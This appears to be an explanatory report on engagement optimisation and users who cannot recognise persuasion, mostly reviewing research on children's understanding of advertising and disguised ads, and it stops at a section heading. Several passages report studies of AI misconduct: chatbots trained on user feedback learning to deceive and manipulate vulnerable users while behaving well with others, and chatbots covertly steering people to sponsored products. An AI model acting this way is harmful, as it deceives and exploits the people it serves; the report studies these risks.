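# Engagement optimisation that exploits users unable to recognise persuasion

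## What it means to exploit a user who cannot recognise persuasion

Engagement optimisation means tuning a product so that people use it more. Operators of video feeds, games, shopping apps and chatbots measure watch time, clicks, return visits, messages sent or purchases, and adjust their software to raise those numbers. They count every user's activity the same way, including that of users who cannot tell that someone is trying to persuade them. The practice causes particular concern when it affects these users. Young children are the largest such group, which also includes some adults with cognitive impairment.

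Suppose a five-year-old opens a video app and finds a video of another child unpacking a toy. That child may have been given the toy or paid to make the video, but the five-year-old thinks the video is a show. She watches to the end, and the app offers her a similar one.

Loose, Hudders and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 children aged four to seven and 35 parents for *A qualitative approach to unravel young children's advertising literacy for YouTube advertising*. The preschool children could recognise television commercials and the advertisements that run before YouTube videos, and they had a basic understanding that these were meant to sell things. They showed neither ability with influencer marketing, in which a popular video-maker promotes a product within their own content. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but the interviews indicate that the difficulty lies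 in the disguised format.

*Unboxing videos fueling kids' tantrums, breeding consumerism*, from CU Boulder, describes a real case. Advertising researcher Harsha Gangadharbatla and his wife Deepti Khedekar, a doctoral student in communication, found an obscure toy on their five-year-old daughter's Santa list. It was a premature baby doll with its own incubator, priced at nearly $60, and she had seen another child unbox it. The couple then surveyed 421 parents of children aged 4 to 10, and 78% said their children regularly watched unboxing videos. Children who watched more also asked for more purchases and were more likely to throw a tantrum when refused. These results are preliminary and rely on parents' reports, and a child who already loves toys may both seek out the videos and pester for the products.

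YouTube tells parents that an algorithm selects recommendations in its Kids app without human review, drawing on the child's watch history and searches. Parents can clear or pause the history, or limit the app to videos they have approved. YouTube also tells video-makers that whether viewers "stick around" is one of the signals it uses to predict what people will watch and enjoy. A child who keeps watching because she mistakes an advertisement for a story therefore produces much the same viewing data as a child who keeps watching because the story is good, though this doesn't prove that YouTube Kids favours unboxing videos.

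### How the software chooses

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), it usually gathers candidate items, scores each one for relevance, and ranks them by score. The score typically reflects predicted engagement, such as how likely the user is to share the item or linger on it.

An engagement objective is the quantity, built from such measurements, that the operator wants the system to raise. It might be minutes watched, or a weighted mix of minutes, clicks and return visits. Most recommenders are built around some form of engagement but also use other signals. On its main service, YouTube also uses dislikes and "not interested" clicks, and it surveys viewers about their satisfaction because watch time alone is an incomplete guide. These surveys work best with viewers who can look back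 on a video and judge whether it was worth their time, which a five-year-old is unlikely to do well.

Personalisation means using data about a user to choose content or replies for that user. YouTube's system compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers to suggest what to watch next. A child who finishes several unboxing videos can therefore change her own recommendations and, very slightly, those of children with similar viewing habits.

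User-feedback training applies a similar idea to chatbots. A developer collects users' conversations with a language model (the software that produces the chatbot's replies) and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer retrains the model to produce more of what users approved of, then repeats the process with the new model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that this appeals to companies because the ratings are free, satisfied users may use the product more, and the model can adapt to individual tastes. They also warn that when a system's score comes from people, anything that sways them can raise it, including telling them something false.

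### Three ways the defence can fail

*Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) draws on a model from food-marketing research that sets four conditions for resisting an advertisement: a person must be aware of the advertising, understand it, have the capacity to resist it, and be motivated to resist. Capacity and motivation can be taken together, since a person who lacks either will give way even if they understand the advertisement. That leaves three failures: not noticing, not understanding and not resisting. Separating them matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a label that says "advertisement" might help someone who failed to notice, but it is not much use to someone who noticed and could not resist.

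The five-year-old watching the unboxing video does not notice the persuasion, and any adult can miss it too if it is disguised well enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With search, where sponsored books appeared near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% chose one. When they told it to persuade and to hide that it was doing so, 40.7% chose one, and participants' average score for correctly identifying the promoted products was 9.5%.

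A child can recognise a commercial by how it looks and sounds without understanding what it is for. Researchers distinguish selling intent, the aim of getting someone to buy, from persuasive intent, the broader aim of changing what someone believes, wants or does. Children usually grasp selling intent first. Something similar may happen in adults whose cognition is declining. Tilkeridou, Moraitou and colleagues (2024), in *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception*, gave 76 older people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment (memory loss that often precedes Alzheimer's disease) a story about a dice game in which a partner could profit by lying. Even participants who sensed that something was wrong tended not to suspect deception or ask for proof. The comparison group were highly educated people in their twenties, so age and schooling could account for some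 of the difference. Judging whether a game partner is lying is also somewhat different from understanding an advertisement.

Explaining persuasion well does not fix a user's failure to resist it. *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) argues that knowing about advertising and using that knowledge are separate skills. Modern advertising works largely through emotion, so children tend to process it with little thought and don't use what they know. Their immature self-control also makes the knowledge harder to apply, even when it does come to mind.

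The experimental evidence mostly fits this account. Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17 and found that greater understanding of advertising did not protect them from its effect on their attitudes. In one of the reviewed experiments, Hudders and Cauberghe studied 180 children. Those aged 10 to 12 identified the commercial content better than those aged 7 to 9, but advertising literacy was not significantly related to what the children thought of the brand. Packer and colleagues conclude that adolescents need protection too. Reward sensitivity changes in early adolescence, self-regulation matures later, and friends' opinions carry unusual weight in between. However, Packer and colleagues could not pool results to measure the influence of age, so their review does not show that a sixteen-year-old is as exposed as a six-year-old.

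Some brain injuries can produce this failure without lowering general intelligence. Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012), in *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, showed misleading advertisements to 18 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The patients had normal intelligence scores, and the researchers had screened out anyone with serious reading or memory problems. On a seven-point scale where lower scores mean more belief in the misleading claim, these patients averaged 3.89, compared with 5.25 for patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 5.10 for healthy people. This difference remained even when the advertisement ended with a disclaimer contradicting the claim, which the patients could read but which did not produce the usual doubt.

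A warning does not necessarily protect other users. In another version of their experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the rate without a warning. A susceptible user is therefore probably best defined as anyone, whatever their age or diagnosis, whose response can be raised by persuasion they do not recognise or cannot resist. This includes young children in a wide range of situations and most adults in only some.

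### When persuasion becomes exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The entry adds that using a weakness is not always wrong, as when a chess player attacks a gap in the opponent's defence. It is hard to say what makes an advantage unfair.

Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as one way to make the distinction. A person who knows that someone is trying to change her mind can argue, ignore it or leave, but a person who does not know cannot consent to the influence and may fail to resist it.

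An engagement system exploits a user only if two conditions are met. The system's gain must depend on the user's inability to recognise the persuasion or act on that recognition, so that the user would not otherwise have clicked or bought. The result must also be against the user's interests. Ordinary advertising to an adult who recognises it as advertising fails the first condition. So does a counting cartoon that a four-year-old watches to the end because she likes it, even though she could not have recognised an advertisement if there had been one.

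The book experiment is a harder case because the chatbot's influence was covert and large, but it is not obvious that anyone lost by it. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was no worse on average than any other. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. The experiment is a weak example of exploitation, but it is still troubling because it shows what a chatbot could do with a bad product.

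The girl's request for the $60 doll plausibly depended on her not knowing why the other child was opening the box, although she might have wanted the doll anyway. Whether she was worse off is arguable, since her parents would pay for the doll and face any quarrel over it, and she might have loved it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition means estimating what would have happened otherwise. That is difficult because people's tastes and beliefs change all the time, often for the better, and it is presumably harder with small children.

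This two-part test is narrower than some philosophers would like. Many accept that a deal can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative because it is unfair. Selling a good toy at a fair price through an advertisement that a child did not recognise as one might be an example. Excluding such cases has a moral drawback, but it keeps attention on users who lose something, and researchers have at least some chance of measuring that loss.

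### Why nobody need intend it

Exploitation may sometimes be deliberate. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, cite press reports of a leaked Facebook document about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure" and helping advertisers reach young people at such moments. Their main argument, though, concerns systems whose designers did not plan to exploit users' vulnerabilities.

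Strümke and colleagues describe a platform that promotes whatever each user engages with. If someone keeps reading about tacos, the platform supplies more taco recipes, which is harmless. If someone with depression lingers on sad and hopeless posts, the platform follows the same rule and supplies more of those, which might deepen the illness while raising engagement. This can happen even if the designers never thought about depression and the database has no field marked "depressed" or "aged five", because a model can form an internal stand-in for such a trait from patterns of behaviour. Strümke and colleagues call this a vulnerability becoming entangled with what the system optimises.

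According to Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. Their example is a recommender that steers users into a long video series, which people keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. The system may have too little data to discover the tactic, or too little influence over people for the tactic to increase its reward, and operators can change the objective. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build, whether or not they intended the outcome.

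### Two claims to test

The worry about susceptible users combines two independent claims. The first is that these users lack a defence that other people have. Evidence from adults complicates this claim, because ordinary adults also miss disguised persuasion and often go along with it even when warned. The claim therefore needs evidence of a difference in degree. Given the same message, young children or adults with certain impairments should recognise the persuasion less often, or yield to it more, than a suitable comparison group. If they responded no differently, they would have no particular vulnerability for a system to exploit.

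The other claim is that optimisation leads a system to exploit some users' inability to recognise persuasion. Such a system would treat susceptible users differently because they respond differently, which is more worrying than serving them badly because it serves everyone badly. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when these made up only 2% of the population, while behaving appropriately with the rest. The simulated users were themselves language models, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in commercial products. Finding out would require access to live systems, which, as Carroll and colleagues point out, companies rarely grant for research that could damage their reputation.

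## How children come to understand persuasive intent

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied how children understand advertising, mostly by showing them television commercials and asking what commercials are for. This research is the main evidence that young children lack a defence against persuasion that older people have. Children gradually learn to tell advertisements from programmes. They then come to understand that advertisers want to sell them something, later that advertisers are trying to change what they think and want, and eventually that such messages deserve some doubt. Estimates of when this happens differ by several years, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as understanding.

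### Telling an advertisement from a programme

Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association (APA) in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* and concluded that children begin to distinguish television programmes from commercials at about four or five. Before then, children often explain a commercial as a scene from the show it interrupts. Afterwards, they tell them apart by surface differences, such as commercials being shorter or funnier.

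Announcements such as "We'll be right back after these messages" generally don't help young children tell commercials from programmes, probably because the announcements look like the programme and often use its characters. Children find the distinction even harder when those characters appear in the commercial itself, as when Fred Flintstone promotes a cereal during a break in *The Flintstones*. The US broadcasting regulator restricts this practice in children's programmes. Even a child who can usually spot a commercial therefore relies on the advertiser to make it look different, which online advertisers often don't do.

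Children's recognition of advertising keeps improving for years. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg surveyed 294 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30 for *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (2010). By about nine or ten, most children recognised television advertising as well as adults did. This is consistent with the earlier figure of four or five, since children can begin to make a distinction long before they make it as reliably as adults.

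### From selling to persuading

A child who watches a toy commercial and thinks "they want me to buy that" understands selling intent but not yet persuasive intent, which is something like "they want me to believe it's more fun than it is". Much of the disagreement about the age at which children understand persuasive intent comes from treating these two thoughts as one.

Robertson and Rossiter's *Children and Commercial Persuasion* (1974) is among the most cited early studies. They interviewed 289 American primary-school boys and reported that about half of the first-graders (aged six or seven), 87% of the third-graders and 99% of the fifth-graders understood persuasive intent. However, these figures included boys who said, for example, that commercials try to make people buy things, which later researchers would class as understanding selling intent.

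Oates, Blades and Gunter (2001) found much lower figures in Britain. According to *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from the Advertising Association, none of their six-year-olds, a quarter of their eight-year-olds and a third of their ten-year-olds discussed advertising in terms of persuasion. Nursery World's *In brief...Young children and advertising* (2001) covers a conference talk by Blades on what appears to be the same research, with 180 children. Some six-year-olds thought commercials were a pause in which viewers could fetch a drink or use the toilet, while eight-year-olds saw them as a way to find out what shops had in stock. These explanations are reasonable, but neither includes the advertiser's intent to persuade. Oates, Blades and colleagues (2003) found a similar pattern in focus groups, reported in *Children's understanding of television advertising*.

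Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) examined selling intent and persuasive intent separately in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*. They showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 from ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia. The children then chose pictures to indicate what television advertising was for and talked about it in groups of three or four. A majority described selling intent by age seven or eight, and 90% did so by 11 or 12. Awareness of persuasive intent grew slowly, reaching only 40% in the oldest group.

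Robertson and Rossiter's 99% and this 40% come from children of nearly the same age. The Australian figure for selling intent is much closer to the American one, so the early researchers were probably measuring mostly selling intent under another name. Mary Martin's 1997 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) has the same problem. It found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding of advertising's intent across 23 studies, but Wilcox and colleagues object that it mixed studies of selling intent with studies of persuasive intent. The result confirms that understanding improves with age, but it doesn't show which kind of understanding improves or at what age.

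In the Dutch survey, children understood selling intent before persuasive intent, but even at 12 they had not reached the adult level on either. The claim that children lack a defence depends more on this difference in degree between children and adults than on any single percentage, and the survey shows the difference at least for ordinary television commercials.

### Learning to doubt the message

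A child who knows that an advertiser wants to persuade her may still take the advertisement at its word. Wilcox and colleagues use a list by the communication researcher Donald Roberts of what an adult takes into account on recognising a commercial:

- the source has interests different from the viewer's
- the source intends to persuade
- persuasive messages are biased
- a biased message calls for a different kind of interpretation from an unbiased one

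Researchers know much less about when children reach the last two. Many studies test only whether a child can say that a commercial is meant to get people to buy something, not whether the child thinks it might exaggerate.

In *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics*, researchers asked 34 advertisers of children's products what they hoped to achieve with each of six tactics, then tested whether 209 children aged 8 to 12 and 96 adults could identify those aims. Understanding rose throughout this age range, with a marked increase at around ten. It also varied by tactic. Children generally understood celebrity endorsement earlier than the others, so a child may recognise why an advert features a celebrity but not why it demonstrates the product.

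Older children can criticise a persuasive tactic quite sharply when someone points it out. De Pauw (2018), in *Children's Advertising Literacy*, held 12 focus groups with 60 children aged 9 to 11 and explained how advertisers hide their messages in entertainment. The children could then discuss whether these practices were appropriate and how they might affect other people. This is encouraging, but a child watching videos alone has no one to explain the tactics.

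### Why it takes so long

The marketing scholar Deborah Roedder John (1999) reviewed 25 years of research on consumer socialisation, or how children learn to act as consumers, and proposed three stages. In the perceptual stage, from about 3 to 7, children judge things by one or two features they can see. In the analytical stage, from about 7 to 11, they can weigh several features and take someone else's point of view, so they begin to understand what an advertiser wants. In the reflective stage, from about 11 to 16, they think about tactics and social meanings and become more sceptical. The stages organise the findings well but don't fully explain why a child moves from one to the next.

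One explanation is that children's general thinking has to mature first. In a 1973 study that Wilcox and colleagues describe, Ward and Wackman interviewed children aged 5 to 12 and grouped them by independent measures of cognitive ability rather than by age. Children in the lowest group, which included 53% of the five- and six-year-olds and 41% of the seven- and eight-year-olds, tended to understand little about persuasive intent. Practice seems to matter less, since children who watch a great deal of television, and so presumably see more commercials, understand them no better than others of the same age.

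The skill most closely involved seems to be theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to see that these can differ from one's own. Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin (2005) argued that children need less of this ability to understand selling intent than to understand persuasive intent. Understanding selling intent means seeing that the advertiser wants the child to do something, whereas persuasive intent involves wanting her to believe or want something, so she has to think about one person's mental state concerning another's.

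Young children can try to persuade people and still not recognise persuasion in an advertisement. Children as young as three will argue and plead for what they want, but their methods are simple. In one experiment that Wilcox and colleagues cite, six-year-olds could not describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of being picked for a team. Children who can't yet do this will presumably struggle to notice when a toy company describes a doll favourably to sell it.

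Moses and Baldwin also drew attention to executive function, the mental abilities people use to monitor and control their thoughts and actions. It includes working memory (holding information in mind while using it), cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking) and inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response). Even a child who understands advertisers' motives must recall that knowledge while a commercial is playing, turn some attention away from the commercial, and resist wanting the product. Inhibitory control improves until young adulthood, so a child may be able to explain advertising years before they can apply that knowledge while watching a commercial.

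Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) gives experience a larger role. In their model, people learn throughout their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and they use this knowledge to interpret and respond to each new attempt. Someone who realises that a salesman's compliment is a tactic will interpret it differently. Friestad and Wright did not assume that people always use their knowledge to resist, since a shopper may recognise a sales pitch and still want to hear it. Their model also helps explain why chatbots could steer the adults towards sponsored books, since a person can know television commercials thoroughly but know very little about how chatbots sell.

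The maturation and experience accounts are compatible. A young child may not learn much from seeing more commercials until she can think about an advertiser's aims, and even an adult has to learn each new tactic. The maturation account gives more reason to treat young children as a separate group, because a four-year-old mostly can't catch up by learning, as an adult can.

### What the tests can miss

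Most of the later age estimates come from interviews, and critics have long argued that young children know more than they can put into words. A five-year-old who is asked what commercials are for has to understand an abstract question, search her memory and compose an answer. She may fail at any of these steps even if she has some idea of what the advertiser wants.

In 1980 Donohue, Henke and Donohue tried to test children's understanding of persuasive intent without relying on speech. They showed children aged three to six a commercial and asked what it was meant to get them to do. The children answered by choosing between a picture of a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket and a picture of a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket, and the researchers concluded that even preschool children understood persuasive intent.

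Wilcox and colleagues cite three later attempts to reproduce this result, all of which failed. With only two pictures, a child who guesses will be right half the time, and a child might also choose the supermarket because that picture shows the product. Even a child who chose knowingly would show only that they linked the commercial with buying, which is at most an understanding of selling intent.

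Simple questions with fixed answers can also overstate what children understand. In *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) showed 296 children aged 8 to 12 three commercials and asked whether each was meant to make them buy the product (selling intent) and whether it was meant to make them like it (persuasive intent). The children averaged 2.47 out of 3 for selling intent and 1.88 for persuasive intent. Random answers would average 1.5, so the score for persuasive intent is not much better than guessing. And because "yes" was always correct, a child who agreed with everything would get full marks.

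Carter and colleagues used both pictures and discussion with the same children, which makes their comparison more useful than one between separate studies. With either method, most children showed that they understood selling intent by age seven or eight. Discussion may still have hidden some children's understanding of persuasive intent, which is harder to put into words or draw. But limited vocabulary is unlikely to be the only reason for the large gap between children's understanding of selling intent and persuasive intent.

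*Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View* (Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues, 2018) argues that interviews and picture questionnaires have probably overestimated, rather than underestimated, what three- to five-year-olds know about advertising. It recommends games instead. One tests recognition without asking for an explanation: children watch television with their hands in their laps and put them on a red square when they think an advertisement has started. To test understanding of intent, the paper suggests that children act out a commercial with dolls, one playing the seller and another the buyer. It is less obvious how to adapt such games to an advertisement hidden inside a video or another game.

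Zarouali and colleagues also distinguish having advertising literacy from using it. A question about advertising in general tests what a child knows. Asking about a commercial she has just watched comes closer to testing what she thought of while watching, although the question itself may prompt the thought. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility*, point out that asking about a commercial's purpose may make some children resist it after the fact, and lead others to express more interest in the product because they think the researcher expects it. A child who answers well in a classroom may not have thought about a commercial's purpose when watching at home.

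### Where to draw the line

The APA task force concluded that children begin to recognise persuasive intent at about age eight. Its members reasoned that children under seven or eight tend to have difficulty with other people's perspectives, that interview studies from several decades had found roughly the same age, and that the main evidence for earlier understanding had failed to replicate. They considered advertising aimed at these children inherently unfair because it exploits their inability to recognise persuasive intent, and recommended that the government restrict it. The FTC had dropped a similar proposal decades earlier.

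The evidence supports protecting children below this line more strongly than it supports treating older children as safe. Wilcox and colleagues cite a finding by Oates, Blades and Gunter that fewer than half of eight-year-olds understood persuasive intent. This supports protecting younger children, but it also implies that most eight-year-olds lack that understanding. The task force acknowledged that mature understanding begins no earlier than seven or eight on average, and that researchers had yet to establish the age at which children's special vulnerability ends. Nearly all its evidence concerned television.

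In its policy statement *Digital Advertising to Children* (Radesky, Reid Chassiakos and colleagues, 2020), the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) agrees that children aged 7 and under have a limited understanding of persuasive intent. Between 7 and 11, children can begin to recognise television advertising and its intent with their parents' help, but they lack the abstract thinking to see advertising as part of a larger commercial system. From about 12, they can identify television advertisements and understand that these aim to change their behaviour. The academy adds that school-aged children and teenagers often cannot resist advertising that reaches them through trusted social networks, celebrity influencers or personalised content, even if they recognise it.

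*Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing* criticises policymakers for seeking a "magic age" at which advertising becomes fair, and cites brain research and marketing studies suggesting that vulnerability may increase in the teenage years. This is compatible with the APA's findings, because a teenager can understand advertising far better than a six-year-old and still find it harder to resist certain products, especially ones that promise popularity.

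The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) has since turned its attention to the products themselves. Its *A Child-Friendly Digital World* introduces a newer policy statement, which observes that companies design most digital platforms to boost engagement and profit rather than to support children's development. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *In New Policy Statement, American Academy of Pediatrics Sounds Alarm about Impact* (2026) dates the statement to January 2026 and welcomes its call to regulate platform design. A rule about design depends less on knowing the exact age at which children understand persuasion.

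### Whether understanding protects

These ages matter for protection only if understanding advertising makes children less likely to be persuaded by it. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper questioned this assumption in *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?* (2006). They compared research on what children understand about advertising at each age with research on how food advertising affects them. The studies did not consistently show that advertising affects teenagers less than young children, as would be expected if literacy were a strong defence. Livingstone and Helsper suggested that different kinds of persuasion work at different ages. Young children may respond to bright colours, jingles and favourite characters, while teenagers respond more to arguments and to the image a product would give them.

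Rozendaal and colleagues tested the assumption in their 2009 survey. They estimated each child's exposure to advertising from how often the child watched six popular programmes, and asked how often the child had wanted toys, food, games and other products after seeing them advertised. Children who saw more advertising wanted more products, and exposure accounted for about 10% of the differences in desire. Neither recognising advertisements nor understanding their selling intent weakened this link.

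Among children aged ten and over, the link between advertising and desire was weaker for those who understood persuasive intent, but among younger children it was stronger for those who understood. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that younger children who know more about advertising take in a commercial's message more easily but have too little mental capacity left to argue with it.

That reversal needs cautious interpretation because the survey questioned children only once. Those who already wanted more products might have paid more attention to commercials and learned more about them. The tests were also short and not very reliable, and the interaction with age was one of several that the researchers examined. The safer conclusion is that knowing about persuasive intent doesn't reliably help children under ten. The survey included nobody under eight, so it cannot show how a five-year-old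 with the same knowledge would respond.

Other studies have found conflicting results. In an experiment with children aged 7 to 13, *When persuasive intent and product's healthiness make a difference for young consumers* reports less favourable food preferences among those who understood an advertisement's persuasive intent. But a literature review by Hoek and colleagues found that most studies linked bringing knowledge of advertising to mind with greater susceptibility. Results were more consistent for critical attitudes, such as disliking advertising or doubting its truthfulness, which tended to go with lower susceptibility. This may be partly because children who don't want a product find it easier to criticise the advertisement.

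*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* argues that emotion and immature self-control can keep children from using what they know about advertising. A lively commercial can also take up so much of a child's attention that little is left for recalling what advertisements are for. On this view, a child's knowledge is useful only if she manages to stop and think.

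Hoek and colleagues studied the role of inhibitory control in 48 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. Each child watched television commercials in one session and clips from a children's news programme in another, a week apart. Indirect tasks measured whether ideas about advertising had come to mind and how strongly the children were drawn to the advertised products. Another task measured inhibitory control by having children respond to some signals and hold back on others. Overall, thinking about advertising was associated with a stronger pull towards the products. This association was weaker in children with better inhibitory control, and it reversed in those who were good at holding back, for whom thinking about advertising was associated with wanting the products less.

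The sample was small, and the pattern did not appear when the children were asked how much they wanted the products. If the pattern is real, two ten-year-olds could explain equally well what advertisers are trying to do and still differ greatly in how much that knowledge protects them.

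## Advertising that does not look like advertising

Young children learn to spot television commercials partly because commercials look and sound different from programmes. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013) lists the cues that may help: commercials are short, come in groups, repeat during the week and have their own jingles, pace and voiceovers.

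Disguised advertising is built into a game, video, conversation or other content so that it does not look like advertising. This removes most of the cues that help people recognise an advert. A company may commission a game built around its brand (an advergame), pay for its product to appear in a film (product placement), or pay an influencer to praise the product in a video. Children see the product during something they have chosen to watch or play, with no break to show where the selling starts.

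Sometimes nothing in the content shows that it is an advertisement. *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the example of a celebrity who tells her followers that she loves her new sweater. The video is an advertisement if the seller paid her or gave her the sweater, but not if she bought it herself and has no ties to the seller. The two videos could be identical, so even an adult would need a label or outside information to tell them apart. Evidence that children are at a particular disadvantage therefore has to come from advertisements that adults can recognise.

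### Advertisements on a web page

In *Young children's ability to recognize advertisements in web page designs*, Ali, Blades and colleagues (2009) showed 401 British and Indonesian children printed web pages made up for the study and asked them to point to anything they thought was an advertisement. Six-year-olds found a quarter of the advertisements, eight-year-olds half, and ten- and twelve-year-olds about three-quarters. Adults who checked the pages found all 27 advertisements and never pointed to anything else.

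Half the advertisements included a price, but this helped only the ten- and twelve-year-olds, so the younger children apparently overlooked the clue. The Indonesian children had used the web less than the British children but did about as well at each age, so experience of the web is unlikely to explain much of the improvement with age.

Blades and colleagues ran a similar test on screen with Chinese children aged 7, 9 and 11, and asked them to explain their choices. The seven-year-olds found only about half the advertisements. Adults usually gave several reasons for each choice, such as the wording or the contrast with the rest of the page. The youngest children mostly said that they were guessing, liked the picture, or had seen the advertisement before, although the researchers had made them all up.

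Many of these seven-year-olds, and all the older children, could explain what advertising is for. Blades and colleagues call this an understanding of persuasive intent, but their test was closer to a test of selling intent. Even so, some of these children knew what advertising was for but couldn't find it on the page. This reverses the order seen with television, where children recognise commercials before they know what commercials are for.

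### Brands inside games, films and videos

The web advertisements in these experiments were separate pictures, but in an advergame the brand is part of the game, and playing takes up attention that a child might otherwise use to wonder who made it. *Children and Adolescents' Advertising Literacy in the Face of New Digital Formats*, an overview by Feijoo, Núñez-Gómez and Álvarez-Flores (2025), cites a 2014 study in which nearly 75% of children aged eight and nine who had received no lessons about advertising did not identify advergames as advertising. In a later South Korean experiment, included in the review by Packer and colleagues, 556 children aged 7 to 11 saw pictures of a game promoting a coffee chain. The younger children were less likely to recognise it as advertising and were less sceptical of advertising.

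Fewer than half of children aged 5 to 11 could identify an influencer advertisement or unboxing video as advertising, according to research by SuperAwesome, a youth marketing company, cited by FTC staff. More could do so when the examples had prominent cues, such as a skip button or an instruction to buy. Children may also simply enjoy advertisements as entertainment. In interviews for *Digital food advertising exposure and perceptions among school-age children*, conducted in Kazakhstan, all the children aged 7 to 10 described food advertisements on social media as entertaining, and few mentioned that anyone wanted them to buy something.

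The European Union bans product placement in children's programmes. But *Disclosing Brand Placement to Young Children*, by De Pauw, Hudders and Cauberghe, points out that children still see it in films for all ages, programmes from countries with laxer rules, and whatever their parents and older siblings are watching.

Advertising embedded in films and games can affect what children choose to eat and drink. Blades and colleagues raise the possibility that advertisements have no effect on children who fail to recognise them, but they also describe a 2004 experiment in which Auty and Lewis showed children one of two clips from the same film. Children whose clip included a family drinking Pepsi were more likely to choose Pepsi over Coca-Cola afterwards. In an experiment that the FTC staff describe, children who had played online games with embedded advertisements for unhealthy snacks went on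 to eat 50% more calories from unhealthy food than children whose games had no such advertisements.

These experiments compare children who saw the brand with children who didn't. They show that disguised advertising can influence children, but they can't show whether recognising it would have weakened the effect.

### What older children recognise on social media

For *Parents' and children's perception on social media advertising* (Feijoo, Bugueño and Sádaba, 2021), interviewers visited 501 homes in Santiago, Chile, in 2018. In each home, they showed a child aged 10 to 14 five real posts from YouTube and five from Instagram, and asked which ones contained advertising. For each of the seven that did, more than half of the children missed the advertising.

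| Platform | Example containing advertising | Children who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Advertisement at the top of the suggested videos | 38.5% |
| YouTube | Two influencers announce that they are the new faces of a sweet brand | 34.7% |
| YouTube | Ordinary video advertisement with a skip button | 29.3% |
| YouTube | Influencer gives away electronic devices | 23% |
| Instagram | Advertisement between users' stories | Almost 50% |
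| Instagram | Selena Gomez with a bottle of Coca-Cola, tagged "#ad" | 37.5% |
| Instagram | Lionel Messi with bottles of wine, unlabelled | 25.9% |

Between 11% and 15% of the children also saw advertising in the three examples that had none. Some of the correct answers were therefore probably guesses, so the 23% for the giveaway probably overstates how many children recognised it as advertising. Fewer than 7% of the children classified every example on a platform correctly. Those aged 13 and 14 generally did better than those aged 10 to 12.

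Feijoo and colleagues conclude that children have most difficulty recognising advertising when a post mixes selling with entertainment and carries no label. The giveaway and the Messi post fit this conclusion, but the skippable advertisement doesn't, since fewer children recognised it than recognised the influencers' announcement. The children knew they were looking for advertising, so they might notice even less of it when browsing at home. Because no adults took the test, the survey can't show how far behind adults these children were.

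The researchers asked a parent in each home which examples the child would recognise. Parents mostly underestimated their children, but overestimated them on the sweet brand announcement and the Gomez post. A parent who assumes that a child can recognise advertising by a favourite celebrity has little reason to step in.

A year later, *When Ads Become Invisible* (Feijoo and Sádaba, 2022) described interviews in 20 of these homes. The children watched a two-minute video containing 17 kinds of mobile advertising. They identified standard advertisements mainly by their format and tended to miss influencers' unmarked promotions, even though they understood advertising in general and could explain that companies use it to get attention and sell products.

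### Paid posts in a personalised feed

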